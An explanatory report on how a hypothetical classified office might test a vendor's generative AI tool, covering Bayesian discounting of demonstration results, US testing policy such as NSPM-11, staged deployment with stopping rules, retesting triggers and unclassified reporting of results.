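Proposals were due on 24 March. The agencies do not appear to have announced an award or published any results since. The government may not publicise work on classified tests, so the lack of news doesn't mean the project has failed. The Defense Innovation Unit says notices of this type describe the problem more broadly than ordinary solicitations do, so the requirements may change before anyone builds anything.

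A finished harness could make rerunning the demonstration questions almost automatic, and a shared secret-level benchmark would be a better filter than a public one. But an office would still need a random sample of its own questions, because a benchmark for the whole government won't contain the office's codes or its source mix.

In May 2024 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, published four testing frameworks covering the model, its integration with other systems, its integration with the people who use it, and its operational use (CDAO 2024). The invented office divides its testing in much the same way, but it begins with the installed system because it can't test the company's model separately. The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), has a section on the frameworks. CDAO's JATIC programme also offers software for testing models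 and reproducing the results.

According to CSIS, the guidelines are detailed but lack a working collection of benchmarks for military tasks. It counted 8,208 studies that benchmarked language models in 2025, up from 54 in 2022, and found that only about 2% of such studies concerned defence. Most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biosecurity. CSIS had an interest in reporting this gap, because it was proposing to build such a collection itself. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* also finds that the department lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses.

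In research for the Pentagon's operational test office, the Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2025) built a prototype harness and tried it on two cases, one involving radio signals and the other language models. The center recommended that future work distinguish more clearly between testing a model and testing the larger system around it, particularly for generative AI.

The department's testing capacity has shrunk. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the operational test office (DOT&E) went from 126 staff to 30 and lost oversight of 90 programmes. On 30 July 2026, the office also moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports to a restricted network, citing the risk that adversaries could use AI to piece together weaknesses. In its *2025 Annual Report*, the office had promised to "reexamine and overhaul" its test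 policy, guidance and manuals, so the rule that leaves out generative AI may change.

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), a commentary that supports faster adoption, argues that the Pentagon expanded its list of AI vendors for the most highly classified networks to eight without adding evaluators to match. It also reports that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

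On the civilian side, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Technology Evaluation in July. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it will grade models on exclusive data in selected areas. If NIST can keep the data from developers, memorised answers should inflate its scores less than they inflate scores on public benchmarks. An office could use the scores to choose which models to bring onto its network for testing.

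## Deciding how much of the demonstration result to reuse

After its local tests, the invented office has two accuracy figures for the same tool, 92% from the demonstration and 75% from its analysts' own questions. It can keep both, because the demonstration supports several claims about the tool, and some of them carry over to a classified network much better than others.

### Which claims carry over

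| Claim | Can the office reuse the demonstration? | Evidence it still needs | The invented tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system can do the task at all | Usually | A rerun of the demonstration questions on the installed system | 352 of 400 right on the rerun |
| One model beats another | If the gap is large and both models ran under the same conditions | A comparison on questions like the office's own | No rival tested locally |
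| Accuracy reaches a given level | Only at a discount | A random sample of local questions | 75%, against a requirement of 85% |
| Severe errors are rare | Hardly ever | For a limit of 1%, 299 random local trials with no severe error | Not yet tested |
| Users work better with it | If a trial compared similar users with and without it | The same comparison with the office's analysts | 80% with the tool and 78% without, so unresolved |

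The easiest claim to reuse is that a system can do a task at all, because a few successes are enough to establish it. The invented tool correctly answered 12 questions about public field messages, so it can read at least some field messages.

A claim that severe errors are rare is much harder to reuse. Suppose none of the 400 demonstration answers placed friendly troops in the wrong town. If the questions were a random sample of the office's work, the office could be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below 1%. But if these errors occur only on field messages, only 20 of the questions could have revealed one, and the error rate on field messages could be as high as 14% at the same confidence level.

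Failures in a demonstration often carry over better than successes. The tool got eight of the 20 questions about public field messages wrong even though those messages contain none of the office's private codes, so the office had good reason to expect trouble with its own messages. A failure deserves less weight if it came from something the office will change, such as a refusal setting.

### Counting the demonstration at a discount

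Pooling the two sets of answers wouldn't measure the model's accuracy on the office's workload, because two-thirds of the questions came from the engineers, a mix the office doesn't have. The pooled result is 368 + 150 = 518 right answers to 600 questions, or 86.3%, which only appears to meet the 85% requirement.

The power prior, introduced by the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen in 2000, lets analysts use earlier data without giving them full weight. In Bayesian statistics, a prior describes what someone believes about a quantity before seeing new data. If the tool has the same chance θ of answering each question correctly, the probability of the demonstration result is proportional to θ<sup>368</sup>(1 − θ)<sup>32</sup>. The power prior raises this expression to the power of a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.1, it becomes θ<sup>36.8</sup>(1 − θ)<sup>3.2</sup>,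 as if the company had asked only 40 questions and the tool had got 92% of them right.

The office then multiplies by the corresponding expression for the local result, θ<sup>150</sup>(1 − θ)<sup>50</sup>. If it had no other reason to favour one accuracy over another, the most probable accuracy is

(150 + 368δ) / (200 + 400δ)

| Discount factor δ | Questions the demonstration counts as | Combined accuracy | Approximate 95% interval |
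|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 75.0% | 69–81% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 77.8% | 73–83% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 83.5% | 80–87% |
| 1 | 400 | 86.3% | 84–89% |

The combined figure reaches 85% only if δ is at least 0.71. Even with full pooling, the interval extends slightly below the requirement.

An office can justify a discount factor from its own records. Suppose that when it bought earlier tools, local accuracy differed from demonstration accuracy with a standard deviation of τ, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards. The new demonstration result is then uncertain because of chance, with variance σ²/*n*<sub>0</sub>, and because of the change of setting, with variance τ². A discounted demonstration has variance σ²/(δ*n*<sub>0</sub>). Setting this equal to the sum of the other two gives

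δ = 1 / (1 + *n*<sub>0</sub>τ²/σ²)

For the invented demonstration, *n*<sub>0</sub> is 400 and σ² is 0.92 × 0.08, or about 0.074. If τ is 4 percentage points, δ is about 0.1. If τ is 10 points, δ is about 0.02 and the 400 questions count as about seven. With that τ, asking more questions wouldn't help, because even an unlimited demonstration counts as only σ²/τ², or about seven questions. If earlier demonstrations usually overstated accuracy, the office should subtract the average overstatement before it applies any discount.

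Few offices have enough past cases to estimate τ well. An office without them can ask experts for a plausible range and check whether the decision changes within it. Here, any factor below 0.71 leaves the combined figure below 85%.

Much of the gap between 92% and 75% comes from the source mix, which the office can correct by reweighting. The reweighted demonstration predicts 72.5% and is equivalent to about 45 questions drawn at random from the office's work. Pooling those at full weight with the local results gives 74.5%, so the choice of discount factor then makes little difference. The office should therefore reweight first and use the discount for differences it can't correct, such as unfamiliar codes.

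The office also has to fix δ before anyone sees the local result. Otherwise an official who wants the tool could try different values until the combined figure passed, then defend 0.75 as fair credit for a careful demonstration. Some versions of the method calculate δ from the data, lowering it when the two results disagree, which is acceptable if the office writes down the rule in advance. Any sensible rule would give the unadjusted demonstration result very little weight here, since the 17-point gap is about five standard errors.

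Defence testers already want to combine evidence in this way. In *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023) report developing Bayesian methods to combine contractors' tests, development tests, simulations and operational tests, so that weapons reach their users sooner. In its manual on operational tests of AI, the Department of Defense also tells testers to make the most of all relevant data, including contractors' own. How much time this saves depends on how closely the contractor's test conditions resembled the real ones.

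### Rules from simulation and industrial safety

Engineers faced similar questions about simulations and safety equipment long before language models. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61 governs military simulations. Verification checks that a simulation does what its designers specified, and validation checks how closely it matches the real world for its intended uses. Accreditation is an official's certification that the simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. A flight simulator accredited for teaching pilots to land would need a separate decision before being used to predict a missile's accuracy. The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing autonomous systems (2025) lists Instruction 5000.61 among the relevant policies.

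An office could treat a demonstration the same way, using it to drop weak candidates but not to approve the winner. This rule still requires a lot of judgement. Freeman and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that verification and validation are relatively well understood, but that accreditation is "often subjective" and that organisational culture and competing interests can interfere.

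Industrial safety standards have a stricter rule. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as a chemical plant's emergency shutdown, lets a manufacturer argue that a component is "proven in use", using its operating record in place of some of the usual evidence about how it was designed. The record must cover a specific configuration, used in conditions that are the same as the new ones or close to them, and the manufacturer must analyse what any differences could do. The manufacturer also needs a reliable record of failures and a long operating history. Showing with 95% confidence that a component fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 demands without a failure.

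The fact that GenAI.mil has more than a million users would be a poor reason to install one of its models in the hypothetical office, where the configuration and documents would be different.

Sharing models between offices creates the same temptation. Under a Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026, the department is to share its AI models internally and across government. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that one part of the department will use a model that another part built and tested for a different mission. He was concerned about civil liberties, but accuracy can suffer for the same reason.

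An organisation can also reuse too little. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, gives the example of an AI system that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance. If the Air Force had certified it and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers would not even have to read the Air Force's evidence. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, accepts that different uses need different arguments, but objects that the services don't share a standard for good evidence. He proposes that each model come with its test results and a description of its test data. The Navy could then test whatever is different about turbines and skip what the Air Force had already established.

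### What American rules require

The main rule for national security systems is now *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It requires agencies to use testing, evaluation, validation and verification to assure the reliability and other qualities of their AI systems. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended conditions. By those definitions, the invented demonstration is some evidence of reliability on the company's questions but very little evidence of robustness.

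NSPM-11 sets no pass mark and doesn't specify how much a developer's own result should count. It left the details to documents that officials had to write. A policy on governing AI in national security systems was due by 3 September, and standard test methods by 3 October. Neither appears to be public. The memorandum requires publication of the test methods only "where appropriate", so officials may have finished them without releasing them.

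These are the other main documents from 2024 to 2026:

| Document | Status | Requirement on testing |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Memorandum 25 and its framework (October 2024) | No longer in force, since NSPM-11 replaced both | The framework required realistic testing of high-impact uses |
| DoD Manual 5000.101 (December 2024) | Applies to the Defense Department but, as issued, not to generative AI | Independent test data, and tests of the model within the larger system |
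| Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | Applies to federal agencies, but not to national security systems | Testing before deployment for high-impact uses |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026, section 1533 (December 2025) | Law | A Pentagon framework of performance standards and test procedures, due by June 2027 according to Courtney |

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns on these issues, criticises the loss of the 2024 framework in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. That framework prohibited some uses and set out concrete steps to protect people's rights. The White House says earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption.

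Officials can also waive some of the remaining requirements. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements that aren't in statute, and Kane and Chaudhry note that these include rules on testing. The Homeland Security directive covers national security systems and keeps its testing requirements for purchases, but the department's chief AI officer can waive any of its requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer has to document the reasons and can't override the law or government-wide policy.

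Two further measures concern developers more than offices. MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* reports that an executive order of 2 June asks companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes an October bill that is not law but would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors.

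The rules are limited partly because the methods are new. The Department of Defense's web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as still emerging. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is non-binding guidance. The department is also short of staff for overseeing AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office found the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete.

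An office with a generative tool therefore has a general duty to test it but little public instruction on how to do so. It has to write and defend its own use claim and pass mark.

### The argument over speed

Supporters of fast adoption can accept everything above about evidence and still think it is a mistake to wait for it. Courtney quotes the January strategy's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". While an office tests a useful tool, its analysts work without it. The developer may also replace the model soon after the test ends, so a long evaluation can produce a precise result about a product nobody will use. Daily work also reveals failures that no tester would have thought of.

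Kane and Chaudhry also favour adoption, but they argue that rushing evaluation undermines it. If nobody has mapped how a model fails, its users learn not to trust it and then work around it. They add that NSPM-11 calls for assurance without naming an office to provide it or directing money to it.

Suppose analysts at the invented office ask 1,000 questions a month. In the trial, analysts scored 2 points higher with the tool than without it, so the office would get about 20 fewer right answers for each month it delayed using the tool. But the interval ran from −6 to +10 points, so the tool's true effect could be anything from 60 fewer right answers a month to 100 more. On accuracy alone, the office loses little by waiting until it knows more.

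The case for moving quickly is stronger if the tool saves analysts time. If a question takes an analyst 30 minutes without the tool and 15 with it, each month of delay adds 250 hours of analysts' work, almost twice the 133 hours experts need to write reference answers for the local test. Nobody in the example has measured the time saved, so the office should measure it before relying on this argument.

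The local test need not cause much delay. Two experts working full time could write the reference answers in just over eight working days. Courtney says security authorisation usually takes three to six months, and the experts can do most of their work during that time because the answers don't depend on the tool. Even the Pentagon's 30-day goal would leave enough time for a test of this size if the office had its questions ready.

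Using the model produces evidence only if someone marks a sample of the answers. Otherwise, after six months of use, the office will have only a count of users and some opinions.

### Staged use

An office can get some of the benefits of speed by starting with work in which mistakes do little damage. Courtney proposes to match testing to risk in this way. Office chatbots would get a 72-hour automated check. Aids to intelligence analysis would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified the model, and weapons would go through the full process. The invented tool would fall into the middle group, but its tasks differ in risk, so the office could release it in stages:

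1. The tool finds passages and shows them to the analyst, who writes her own answer. She can still miss a document that the search overlooked, so she keeps her ordinary search program.
2. The tool also drafts answers to questions about news and official reports, and the analyst opens every cited passage before she uses a draft.
3. The tool drafts answers about field messages, but only after a repaired version has met the 85% requirement in a new local test. Questions about friendly troops stay out until the tool has also passed a test for severe errors.

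The demonstration is most useful at the second stage. Reweighting its results to the office's mix of news and official reports gives a predicted accuracy of about 91% on those questions. The local sample should include about 80 of them, enough to show whether the tool does far worse.

Each stage also needs a stopping rule, which the office should write before the stage begins. For example, an expert could mark 25 randomly chosen drafts each week, which would take about a day at 20 minutes each, and the office would withdraw the drafting function if eight or more were wrong. If true accuracy were 90%, the chance of withdrawing it would be 0.2% in any week and about 6% over half a year. If accuracy fell to 60%, the chance of withdrawing it in the first week would be 85%. A fall to 75% would take longer to detect, but probably less than a month. The office could also stop after any single severe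 error.

Stopping the use of a tool becomes harder once analysts depend on it, so the written rule should name the person who can switch it off. Success at the second stage does not justify skipping the test for the third. A proven-in-use argument requires a record of operation under similar conditions, and six good months with news articles do not provide one.

### When to test again

A local result stays usable while the system, the work and the people remain roughly as they were. The office should test again when:

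- The model, instructions, search index, filters or text limit change. Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure that a vendor can't materially modify a system without the government's knowledge, so the office should at least hear about a new version.
- The source mix moves, for example towards field messages.
- New codes, report formats or marking rules come into use.
- The tool goes to a different group of analysts, or analysts start to use it for a different decision.
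- The weekly sample triggers the stopping rule, or someone finds a severe error.

The office can match the size of the retest to the change. A new text limit may require rerunning only the 400 demonstration questions, while a new model requires the local questions as well. If engineers have used the local questions to tune the tool, the office needs new ones. Under the Department of Defense's manual, the independent test set should also grow over time.

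Some changes happen without warning, such as an opponent starting to plant false messages. Courtney therefore recommends automatically monitoring every AI system in use and updating the evidence for it yearly, with quarterly reviews for the Pentagon's priority projects. For the invented office, a yearly test on a fresh random sample would be a reasonable minimum.

### Reporting to someone who can't see the results

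The person who decides on the contract may not be cleared for the test questions, the source mix or even the exact score. She still needs to know what the office tested and whether the tool passed. Cleared staff can often write a summary that leaves out the sensitive details, such as this one:

Cleared staff tested the installed tool on more than 150 questions they drew at random from analysts' recent work. Its accuracy was below the 85% minimum the office had set before the test. The office recommends using the tool only to find documents. The test result no longer applies if the model or the search index changes.

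The office reveals much less by saying whether the model met a threshold than by giving its score. The company could use an exact score, such as the predicted 72.5%, to work out the share of field messages in the office's work to within a few percentage points. If the office gave only a range of 70% to 80%, the company could place that share only between 33% and 71%. If the office said only "below 85%", the company could infer only that the share is at least 17%. An official with the authority to release information still has to review the wording alongside any earlier summaries.

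The summary should allow a verdict of passed, failed or unresolved. Without the third option, staff would have to report the trial of analysts with and without the tool as a success or a failure, when it was neither. The decision-maker can't check the verdict herself, so a cleared person from outside the office should read the full results and confirm in writing that the summary is fair. That person can also confirm that the office set its threshold and discount factor before the test.

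Staff may also withhold more than they need to. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports an October 2026 memo in which the deputy secretary blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications that trap data. The article also describes an earlier Air Force notice that mentioned frequent overclassification. An office can reduce the problem by planning the unclassified summary before the test and asking the reviewing official which figures it may contain. The rerun of the demonstration questions is a good candidate for release because its questions and documents are public. A decision-maker who learns that the tool scored 92% at the company and 88% on the classified network can at least see how much the installation itself lowered the score.
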